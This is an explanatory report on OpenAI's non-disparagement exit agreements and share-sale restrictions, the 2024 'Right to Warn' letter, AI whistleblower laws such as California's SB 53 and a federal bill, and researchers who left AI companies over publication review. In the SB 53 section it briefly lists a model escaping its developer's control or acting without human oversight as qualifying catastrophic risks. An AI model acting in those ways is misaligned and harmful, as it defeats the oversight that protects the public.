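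OpenAI made an exception for mutual clauses, in which the company also promised not to criticise the employee. Ordinary staff rarely have the bargaining power to get such a promise, so the exception mainly affected senior people. Piper believed that it applied to Sutskever, and probably to the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had left OpenAI to found it. If so, some of the people best placed to compare the two companies may still have been bound not to criticise OpenAI after most of their former colleagues had been released.

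The release was also less legally certain than a new contract would have been. Barnes received an informal email, although under her original agreement she and OpenAI could change the terms only in a document they both signed. Some emails said that OpenAI did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, and that intention could change. Still, a court would probably be unsympathetic to OpenAI if it sued someone after telling them in writing that they could speak. Barnes had also received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

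OpenAI emailed a former employee who had worked there in 2017, releasing him from his promise not to criticise the company, but the email didn't mention the secrecy clause. He wanted to announce his release, but that would have revealed the original promise, which he had agreed never to disclose. He wrote to OpenAI's personnel department and got permission before saying anything publicly. He thought he might have been unusually cautious. OpenAI had worded its emails to more recent staff differently, and many of them had no such difficulty.

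In the following weeks only five people publicly confirmed their release, and some observers suspected that OpenAI had quietly left out its most prominent critics. Piper thought this unlikely. About half a dozen people she had been in contact with before the memo later told her they had been released, and many others had confirmed it since. Some people who had signed before 2019 hadn't received an email, but those she knew of were released when they asked. Her sample wasn't random, but former employees who were still bound had an obvious reason to contact her, and the only ones she had heard from had mutual clauses. Most people probably didn't want to make a public statement.

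### Access to share sales after the memo

The memo protected people's units but didn't guarantee that they could sell them. In late May a former employee emailed OpenAI to ask under what circumstances, if any, it would exclude someone from tender offers. He hadn't received an answer by 11 June, CNBC reported. The paperwork for departing staff had required anyone who wanted to sell to comply with all company policies "as determined by OpenAI", which could have covered almost anything. Another employee, who had just resigned, asked Altman on an internal message board how the company could be trusted with AGI when it had threatened people for leaving.

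OpenAI replied that it had offered all eligible current and former employees the same price in the past, regardless of where they worked or what they had signed. But in at least two tender offers, current employees could sell up to $10 million of their units, while former employees could sell only $2 million and usually had to wait months longer. Suppose two colleagues each held $12 million of units and one resigned. At a constant price, the one who stayed could sell everything in two annual sales. The one who left would need six, and would have to stay on good enough terms with the company to take part in all of them.

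OpenAI had a separate process for former staff who had joined competitors because, it said, the law required it to give all buyers and sellers in a tender offer certain information, which had included unannounced deals with Microsoft. That is a good reason to keep a rival's employees out of the main sale, but it doesn't explain why someone who had left to write or campaign should have a lower selling limit than a current employee. OpenAI said it dealt with former staff separately to avoid delaying sales for current staff and to find out first how much current staff wanted to sell. This was convenient for OpenAI but considerably disadvantaged people who had already done the work. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but was far from the only private company to do so.

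Later in June, the month of the AI company staff's open letter on a right to warn, OpenAI gave way on most of this. It set the same sale limit for current and former staff and stopped excluding people who worked for competitors, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). It also said that it wouldn't enforce any provision forcing people to sell at fair market value, and that it would rewrite the documents to match. Current staff kept their priority over former staff, which later applied in the December 2024 sale. The new document also left open whether former staff could join the "donation rounds" in which OpenAI let current employees give vested equity to charity. That mattered to people who had planned to donate much of their wealth. Barnes, for example, had pledged 80% of her equity to charity in 2021, but OpenAI wouldn't let her donate it directly.

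Vox had urged OpenAI to promise never to exclude people from a sale for criticising the company. Equal limits were a large improvement, but they fell short of that promise. The best evidence on whether former staff could sell in practice comes from later tender offers. In August 2025, *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported that both current and former employees planned to take part in the next one. About 600 people sold $6.6 billion of equity that October, an average of $11 million each, according to CzechCrunch's *Včera ajťáci, dnes mají miliony dolarů na účtech*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI had raised the individual limit from $10 million to $30 million, and 75 people reached the new limit.

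These figures show that leaving OpenAI no longer excluded people from its share sales. They don't show how many of the sellers were former staff, or whether any were prominent critics. Later that month, OpenAI restructured and converted the profit participation units at the centre of the dispute into ordinary equity, but tender offers were still needed.

### Evidence from Musk's lawsuit

In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a federal judge to consider their views in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and Altman. They argued that OpenAI was abandoning the nonprofit mission that had attracted them. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* that the group included Kokotajlo, Hilton and Krueger. Two years earlier, Hilton had signed a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. For him, at least, being released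 from that promise had made a practical difference, because he was now publicly accusing the company of betraying its purpose.

Todor Markov, another of the twelve, added a declaration about the exit agreements. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of the agreements and how involved he was in them. Markov concluded that Altman was probably also lying about other important things, including whether OpenAI was sincere about its charter, in which it had promised to put safety first. OpenAI didn't respond directly to the accusations about Altman, but said that its nonprofit would remain in place and its mission would stay the same.

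Markov's declaration adds less to the evidence than its language suggests. In the part that The Decoder quoted, he reasoned from Altman's denial and the signed documents that later surfaced, both of which had been public since May 2024. He didn't describe, for example, a meeting at which Altman discussed the clauses. He also worked for Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, by the time he made the declaration. But he had a strong financial reason not to help Musk. He told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if the lawsuit succeeded. He probably believed what he wrote, even if he had no more direct knowledge of what Altman knew than other employees did.

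Markov's case also shows how much had changed in a year. In the spring of 2024, an OpenAI employee who resigned could expect to lose their equity for refusing to promise silence. In 2025, Markov attacked the chief executive by name in a court filing while most of his savings may still have depended on the company. The financial risk he described was that whatever Musk might win could reduce the value of his equity. He didn't mention fearing that he would lose his units or be kept out of the next sale.

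The judge declined to accept the former employees' brief, saying it contained factual assertions and didn't help with the legal questions. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about whether he had a history of deceiving people in business, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The jury found for Altman because Musk had sued too late, The National Law Review reported, and didn't decide the merits of Musk's claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's conversion from a nonprofit, so the verdict is no evidence either way about what Altman knew of the exit agreements.

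## The demand for a right to warn, and the laws that followed

On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after the first report on OpenAI's exit agreements, thirteen current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI had just begun releasing former staff from their promises not to criticise it. The signatories wanted all advanced AI companies to abandon agreements containing such promises. They also wanted protection for people who reveal confidential information about serious risks after other ways of raising them have failed.

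### Who signed

TIME reported that eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and Hilton, who had signed it, both signed the letter by name. Eight signatories had left their companies and five still worked there. The four still at OpenAI stayed anonymous, so Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic, was the only current employee to sign by name.

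The signatories wrote that some of them reasonably feared retaliation. Consistent with that, some signed anonymously, including two former OpenAI employees, although the company had promised twelve days earlier not to cancel anyone's vested equity. Those two may not have trusted the promise, or they may have wanted to spare friends who still worked there. But readers can't tell whether an unnamed signatory ran safety tests or worked in an unrelated department. Hinton endorsed the letter, as did Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with him, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook.

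### The four principles

The first principle is that a company won't make or enforce any agreement that bars criticism over risks, and won't punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". That phrase seems broad enough to cover exclusion from tender offers. The principle applies only to criticism about risk, so a company that adopted it could still make departing staff promise not to criticize the chief executive's management.

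Under the second, companies would set up a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The signatories wanted staff to be able to check that the system was anonymous, instead of having to trust the company not to try to identify them, as they do with an ordinary hotline.

The third asks companies to support a culture of open criticism and to let current and former employees raise risk concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets. Ruth, the hypothetical safety researcher whose company shortened its tests to meet a launch date, could tell a newspaper that the company's published safety report was thin and still keep her job.

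The fourth principle is the most contentious. It would stop companies from retaliating against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that staff should avoid revealing secrets unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. Until then, they wanted staff to be free to go public. Under this principle, Ruth could tell the newspaper how many days the tests had taken if no such process existed.

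A company could reasonably object that this leaves too much to the employee, who would have to judge whether the process was adequate, whether it had failed and which secrets the public needed. If she judged badly, nobody could make the information secret again. But companies could reduce that danger by building a process that staff trusted. Without the fourth principle, a company could receive a warning, ignore it and use a confidentiality agreement to keep it quiet.

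### Dangers that break no law

The signatories' main legal argument was that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. In June 2024 no US statute required a company to test a new AI model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. If Ruth had reported then that her company was rushing its tests, the decision she reported might have been reckless but would probably have been legal.

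The argument was right about California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. It doesn't protect them for reporting a serious danger to the public that violates no law. The argument was less accurate about the whole country, since New York protects reports of danger, even when the danger is to only one person.

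One argument for protecting only reports of illegal acts is that a court can usually decide whether a company broke a rule, while experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone might see a danger in every new model. Lawmakers can deal with this by requiring the danger to be specific and the employee's belief to be reasonable. US courts have some experience with such a test, because the law already protects federal civil servants who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, count three decades of case law on the phrase.

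Lawmakers could also close the gap by making more of the risky conduct illegal. If the law requires a company to follow its published safety plan, an employee who reports that it ignored the plan is reporting illegal conduct, and even a traditional whistleblower statute will protect her.

### How the companies responded

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It said it already had an anonymous hotline for staff. Google declined to comment. A week before the letter, OpenAI had announced a Safety and Security Committee, which included many of its board members, according to VentureBeat. Neither the hotline nor the committee was the independent outside body the signatories had asked for.

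None of the three frontier AI companies appears to have publicly committed to all four principles. OpenAI has come closest on the first, by changing its exit agreements and share sales in May and June 2024, but Google DeepMind reportedly still uses British contracts that bar criticism for life. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over what it called mishandled information, which hardly suggests that it has accepted the fourth principle. The researchers dispute the accusation, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026).

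### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, about the company's agreements with staff. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to impede people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency, including through confidentiality agreements. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive the rewards the SEC pays for useful reports. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy safeguarded the right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork.

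The SEC doesn't appear to have announced any action against OpenAI over the complaint. This is weak evidence about the complaint's merits, because the agency usually keeps investigations confidential and can close them without telling the public.

The rule the whistleblowers had chosen suited their problem because an agreement that discourages people from contacting the SEC can break it by itself. They didn't have to show that OpenAI's technology was dangerous or that the company had punished anybody. But the rule protects only reports about securities violations, so it would help Ruth if her company had misled investors about its tests, but not if it had told them the truth and released a dangerous model anyway.

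### California's law

California closed part of the gap in September 2025 with *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), known as SB 53. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) describes the law's protections as a response to concerns raised by staff at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it imposes extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

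SB 53 lets only some employees report a danger that breaks no law. It calls them "covered employees" and defines them as those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include injuries caused by losing control of a model and harm caused by the theft of one. Ruth almost certainly qualifies because she tests models for safety. It's less clear whether a security engineer or a researcher who trains models would qualify. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but that courts may have to decide. Contractors aren't covered, although AI companies often use them to test models.

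The danger itself must be very large. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

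- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

LawAI points out that under these limits a risk of 49 deaths apparently doesn't qualify, and that a cyberattack directed by a human falls outside the definition however many people it harms. An employee worried about an unfamiliar technology can seldom estimate the death toll, so she may stay silent because she can't tell whether her concern qualifies.

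Covered employees may report such a danger to California's Attorney General, to a federal authority, to someone with authority over them, or to another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct it. The company may not retaliate, and it may not make or enforce any contract that prevents the report. So its confidentiality agreement can't stop Ruth from giving the Attorney General her test results.

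Reports of lawbreaking have wider protection, because the state's general whistleblower law covers every employee. SB 53 gives those employees more to report by requiring large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and not make materially false statements about it. If Ruth's company had promised in its plan to spend six weeks on certain tests but had spent nine days, any employee who found out could report that to the authorities without having to show that 50 people might die. If the company had promised only "appropriate" testing, the employee would have a much weaker case.

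SB 53 also makes part of the letter's second principle compulsory. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any who are accused in them. But the act doesn't require the anonymity to be verifiable, and LawAI warns that companies can probably work out who sent a report, especially if only a few people are allowed to use the channel.

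Even with a legal right to report, an employee who loses her job may find it hard to prove why. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

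Under SB 53, once a covered employee shows that her protected report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also ask a court for a temporary order against the company, and the judge must consider how the dismissal might frighten her colleagues. But these rules wouldn't help someone who objected to a product that posed no catastrophic risk and broke no law.

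The penalties are small for companies of this size. A state official can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, while other violations of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million each. A lawsuit by the employee is probably a stronger deterrent. LawAI also doubts that a report of danger would achieve much, because the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law.

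### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. In an argument close to the letter's, he said that AI companies' severance and confidentiality agreements discouraged current and former staff from making disclosures to the federal government, according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

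The bill would go further than California's law in several respects. It covers former employees and independent contractors by name. Those covered could report violations of federal law involving AI, or weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology. They could also report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and the danger wouldn't have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. Reports could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or someone inside the company with the power to act. A company couldn't use a confidentiality agreement to punish a protected report, and an employee who won her case could get her job back with double back pay.

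Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to its wording on failing to respond appropriately. Ruth would have to show that the danger existed and that her company had handled it badly. The company could hold two meetings, add a minor safeguard and argue that it had responded. They also note that the bill doesn't cover violations of state law, so it wouldn't protect someone for reporting a breach of SB 53 unless the same conduct broke a federal law or met the test for danger.

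The bill would also leave out many people who test models for outside organisations. A researcher at METR, for example, may see that a company has reported its test results selectively, but she works for METR, which may have only an unpaid partnership with the company. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone with access to an unreleased system under a written agreement.

The bill provides for double back pay, but courts haven't settled how unvested equity counts. If Ruth's company fired her after thirty months, she would lose 1,800 unvested units, worth $378,000 at the price OpenAI staff received in December 2024. Even if she won her case, she might not recover all of it.

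Ruth can't use any of these protections yet. The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and 22 groups urged the committee's chairman to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

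If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, with a Republican still in the White House. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects openings for AI laws with bipartisan support, but considers their scope and timing uncertain.

### The European Union

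The EU protects whistleblowers through a 2019 directive, which member states implement through their own laws. Since August 2026 the directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It still applies only to breaches of the law, which is the limitation the letter's signatories complained about. That limitation matters less under the AI Act, which requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A company that ignored a serious danger might well be breaking the law.

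The directive also protects more people than SB 53, including contractors, former staff and, as LawAI notes, family members. This could matter in a field where both partners in a couple often work for AI companies. The directive protects people who go public if they have reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. This resembles the letter's fourth principle, except that the law, and ultimately a court, sets the conditions.

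An employee in Paris or Dublin could rely on these rules. They probably wouldn't help Ruth much if she worked in San Francisco under a Californian contract, even if her company sold its models across Europe. Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, has left the EU and has its own whistleblower law.

### Federal plans to override state AI laws

Congress could weaken California's protections by passing a law that overrides state AI laws, since SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered onerous. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) quotes Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, as objecting that "an executive order can't block states".

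In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that, for three years, would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but leave generally applicable laws alone, as Hendrix (2026) explains in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft also included whistleblower protections. They later divided it into separate bills, one of which, the FRONTIER Act, contains safety rules for the most capable models. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

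California's general whistleblower law would almost certainly survive such a measure, because it applies to every industry. The special protection for covered employees is harder to classify. An employee could argue that it regulates employment, because it is part of the Labor Code. A company could argue that it regulates AI development, because it applies only to developers of very large AI models and was passed in an AI safety act. If the company won, Ruth would lose her right to report a danger that involved no violation of the law, unless Congress had replaced it with something similar.

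The general law might also protect fewer reports in practice. If state law no longer required companies to follow their published safety plans, an employee who saw a company ignore its plan might have no violation to report. Replacement federal duties could restore that protection, since breaking them would also be illegal.

The latest version of the plan threatens state protections less. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only state AI laws less strict than the federal one, and may proceed without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

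Anthropic has privately circulated its own draft federal law. The podcast host Rob Wiblin criticised it because it would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents, which would undo most of California's act. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part that overrides state law. Wiblin was mainly worried about who could halt dangerous training, but removing the publishing and reporting requirements would also leave employees with fewer violations to report.

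### Three people who speak

Suppose Ruth and her colleague Omar learn that their company's unreleased model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon, and that executives plan to release it anyway. Lena left the company last year and knows nothing about the model. All three live in California.

Ruth reports the results to the state's Attorney General. She is a covered employee, the law covers this kind of danger, and the Attorney General is an approved recipient. SB 53 therefore protects her if her belief was reasonable, even if the company later shows that it was wrong. The company can't lawfully fire her for the report or enforce her confidentiality agreement to prevent it. If she were a contractor doing the same job, SB 53 wouldn't protect her, but the federal bill probably would.

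Omar, also a safety researcher, gives the same results to a journalist. His information is just as accurate, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects reports to journalists. His company can fire him and perhaps sue him for breaking his confidentiality agreement. The constitutional right to free speech won't help him much, because it restrains the government, not private employers. The interview would be unprotected even if he had gone to the Attorney General first and heard nothing for months. Reporting to both might even weaken his legal position, since the company could say it fired him for the leak and would have done so even without the protected report.

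Gitau and colleagues would change this by protecting public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Critics could fairly answer that a newspaper can't keep a secret about biological weapons as well as a government office can. That is a good reason for Omar to describe the danger without the technical details, but current US whistleblower law doesn't clearly protect him even then.

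Lena publishes an essay arguing that her former employer and its competitors are moving too fast. Her confidentiality agreement doesn't stop her, because she uses only public information. No whistleblower law protects the essay, because she isn't reporting anything to an authority. But if she signed no non-disparagement clause, she hardly needs that protection, since she has broken no promise and the company can no longer fire her. She can say in public what Ruth, despite her legal rights, can safely say only to a few officials and managers.

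If Lena did sign such a clause, her position is much worse. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent a covered employee from making protected reports, and the federal bill would stop companies from using confidentiality agreements against people who make such reports. Neither bans a promise not to criticise a company in public. Her former employer could try to enforce the clause, and if she still held shares, the company might exclude her from the next tender offer. The letter's first principle would have protected her from both, but it is voluntary. An employee who received OpenAI's old exit agreement today could rely on SB 53 to report a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, at least while still employed. SB 53 would not protect the kind of public criticism that Kokotajlo was willing to give up his equity to make.

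## Leaving to publish: Miles Brundage and other researchers

Some researchers have said they left AI companies partly because their papers were held up in internal review. Whistleblower laws don't help in these cases, because they protect people who report a danger to the authorities. Miles Brundage described this problem in October 2024, in his last week at OpenAI, though his complaint was much milder than press summaries suggest.

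### Brundage's three reasons

Brundage worked at OpenAI for more than six years, first as a research scientist on the policy team, then as head of policy research, and finally as senior adviser on AGI readiness. His teams started the programme in which outsiders look for dangerous flaws in OpenAI's models. They also led the work on the first several system cards, which OpenAI publishes to describe a model's risks and how it tested for them.

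In discussing opportunity costs, Brundage complained about the publication rules, which he had helped write. He also thought some of his research would have more influence if it came from outside the industry.

Brundage wrote that it was hard to publish on everything he cared about, but OpenAI had not kept him from publishing on the subjects he planned to study next. Later in the essay he listed six, from forecasting AI progress to the governance of computing power, and said he had already published on all of them before and during his time at the company. He expected his angle and "the speed with which I will share my findings" to differ from what was possible in industry, so review had probably slowed him down and limited his approach to these subjects. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* gave the publishing constraints as his only reason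 for leaving and left out his view that some of them were reasonable.

Brundage wanted to be less biased, and he found it difficult to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day. Even if OpenAI had waived review for all his papers, that wouldn't have changed, and outsiders wouldn't have been more willing to believe him.

Brundage also felt that he had done much of what he came to OpenAI to do. He advised on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI, and he had already told the executives and the board what he thought OpenAI lacked. Preparing the world included working out how governments should regulate OpenAI and its competitors, and he thought he could do that better from outside.

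Brundage thanked more than two dozen people for comments on earlier versions of the essay, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. He didn't say whether they had asked for changes, and their comments may have softened it. Brundage still wrote in the published version that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier AI company is ready for AGI. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find that controversial.

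When Brundage left, OpenAI offered his next project funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones, and assured him that it wouldn't review the work before publication. He appreciated the offer but hadn't decided whether to accept it, because the support might compromise his independence or make others think it had. The offer suggests that OpenAI was less concerned about the subjects he wrote on than about the papers carrying its name.

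### How a review can stop a paper without forbidding an opinion

Suppose Ruth, the safety researcher, finishes her paper comparing how AI companies test their models. One table shows how long five companies tested their latest releases, and her employer ranks fourth. Nobody at the company minds her opinion that the industry tests too little, which she has stated at a conference.

One reviewer thinks the paper touches on strategy and asks her to wait six months. By then, three of the five companies have replaced the models in the table. Nobody has disputed anything in the paper, but it now describes products that few people use.

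A lawyer then asks her, reasonably, to remove her own company's figures because they come from internal records. Without them, the only companies criticised are competitors, and someone in communications worries that the paper looks like an attack. Ruth takes out the names, which leaves the finding that some companies test their models for longer than others.

The number of reviewers matters too. If five reviewers must approve each paper and each independently approves 85%, only 44% of papers pass, though every reviewer can truthfully say they approve most of them. Real reviewers tend to object to the same papers, so more than 44% would pass overall, but awkward papers would be less likely to. Ruth may give up after the third meeting without the company ever having refused her anything.

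She can still tell people that companies test too little, but she can't show them the table.

### The breakup of Brundage's team

OpenAI split up the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with him on policy research, resigned in late 2024 after almost three and a half years at the company. She published her farewell message to colleagues, in which she wrote that after Brundage left and the team ended, she believed she could pursue OpenAI's mission more effectively from outside.

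Campbell didn't mention publication review in her message. She was glad that OpenAI had supported neglected and slightly odd research, including work on whether AI systems might be sentient, but she could no longer see a place for it there. She also advised her colleagues to try to say true things even when they were inconvenient. She may have been hinting that people at OpenAI had stopped doing so, or just giving good advice. Her case shows that a company can end a line of research by reorganising, without rejecting any papers.

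OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered her message publicly. When Brundage announced his departure, he had said he was helping to move some of the team's projects to a new group called Mission Alignment, so the company hadn't planned to drop all of the work.

His team had until recently included OpenAI's economic researchers, who moved to the company's first chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which relayed an investigation by WIRED, he had become frustrated with limits on publishing certain kinds of work. In his farewell message he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team also left.

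Current and former insiders told WIRED anonymously that OpenAI had become more cautious about releasing work on economic harms such as job losses, and preferred favourable results. eWeek gives an example of a favourable result, a report that AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day. According to Gizmodo, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who is known for managing political crises. If so, the economists worked under an executive whose job included protecting OpenAI's reputation. The company would then have had a motive and an opportunity to hold back bad news, but this doesn't show that anyone did.

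OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team rigorously analyzed both benefits and "societal impacts or disruptions". Kwon told staff in an internal message that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that people expected it to take responsibility for the outcomes because it was also "an actor in the world" that had created the technology under study.

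Kwon's message is hard to interpret. He may have wanted economists who found a problem to propose a solution too. He may also have wanted them to consider the consequences for OpenAI before publishing, which is close to what Cunningham complained about. Friedlander's answer is clearer but doesn't settle the matter, because a team can publish more papers and still leave out the unwelcome ones. Suppose it completes ten sound studies, five finding that AI destroys jobs and five finding that it creates them. If OpenAI releases one of the first group and four of the second, policymakers get a badly distorted picture even though every published paper is accurate.

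Nobody has shown that OpenAI suppressed research. The press reports don't identify a blocked paper or a concealed finding, and the words attributed to Cunningham are milder than eWeek's headline. He also published some of his work while at OpenAI. *Tom Cunningham*, a staff profile from METR, the model-testing organisation he later joined, says that he co-authored research at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT. The reports are decent evidence that members of the team thought the company favoured good news, but weaker evidence about how many findings it held back.

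OpenAI has since published *The AI jobs transition framework*, in which it warns against "overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run impact" and promises to share data widely with workers, companies and policymakers. The study was fairly reassuring. Morningstar reported that, for one group of jobs, OpenAI considered reorganisation or expansion more likely than outright losses. An honest economist could easily reach that conclusion, but a company that released only welcome findings would have published it too. A gloomy study from the same team would be better evidence that OpenAI also publishes unwelcome findings.

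### Zoë Hitzig's resignation over advertising

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, after two years as a researcher, because the company had begun putting advertisements in ChatGPT. She explained her decision in a guest essay for The New York Times. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she had helped shape how the company built and priced its models and had guided its safety policies.

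Hitzig thought that using what people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs to sell advertising created a serious risk of manipulation, as The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* explains. She didn't object to all advertising, since models are expensive to run. OpenAI had already said that ads wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers and that it wouldn't sell users' data to advertisers. These promises don't fully answer her concern, because she doubted that the company would keep them once it depended on the income.

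Her case only partly resembles Brundage's. She said she left because of a business decision, and in the reported parts of her essay she doesn't claim that OpenAI had blocked her research. But she immediately used her freedom in a way that would have been very difficult for an employee. A company might approve a staff paper on the risks of advertising in chatbots, but it seems much less likely to approve a newspaper essay by a current researcher arguing that customers shouldn't trust it.

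### Google's disputes over papers

Google's best-known dispute over publication review was in December 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team there, had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with colleagues and outside academics. The paper argued that large language models used a great deal of energy, absorbed prejudice from their training text, and could mislead people by writing fluently without understanding. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it.

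Gebru asked who had made the objections and what exactly they were, and said that if Google wouldn't meet her conditions she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and criticised an email she had sent to colleagues. She said Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for review a day before the deadline, when the company needed two weeks to review it. He also said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues answered that Google rarely enforced the two-week rule.

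The paper appeared at an academic conference in March 2021, so outside reviewers had accepted it. That weakens Dean's objection to its quality, although a company may reasonably set a higher standard than a conference for work that carries its name. Even if Dean was right about the missing research, the usual remedy would have been to ask the authors to add it. Gebru's case differs from Brundage's because she didn't leave in order to speak. But her dispute gave Google's researchers a reason to be careful, because they had seen a senior colleague lose her job after an argument about review.

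Nicholas Carlini, a more recent critic, left on better terms. He studies how attackers can make AI models misbehave or leak information. He joined Google in 2018, and after a merger his group became part of Google DeepMind. Carlini (2025) explained in *Career Update* that he was leaving because getting papers approved had become considerably harder and he could no longer do his most important work effectively. He had been publishing steadily, so outsiders might not have noticed a problem, but he said he had managed it only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say".

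He thought that research on security flaws should be open by default, because the field still has a lot to learn and no organisation will work everything out alone. He also wanted scientific papers to be free of public relations language and "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". Publishing a flaw can help attackers exploit it, so security researchers usually tell the company privately first and give it time, often about 90 days, to fix the problem. That risk is a good reason for a short delay, but not for editing a paper to make the company look better.

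Carlini blamed DeepMind's leadership and praised his own managers. He kept the details of his internal complaints private because he saw no compelling public interest in them, so readers can't judge whether the reviewers had good reasons. He then joined Anthropic for a year, although he had considered a university post and had potential funders for a nonprofit. After more than twenty hours of conversations there, he believed Anthropic published its safety research and kept its methods for training better models secret. He admitted that he had received special assurances and didn't know whether anyone else would get them. His choice suggests that a researcher can escape one company's publication rules without leaving the industry, at least if he is well known enough to negotiate.

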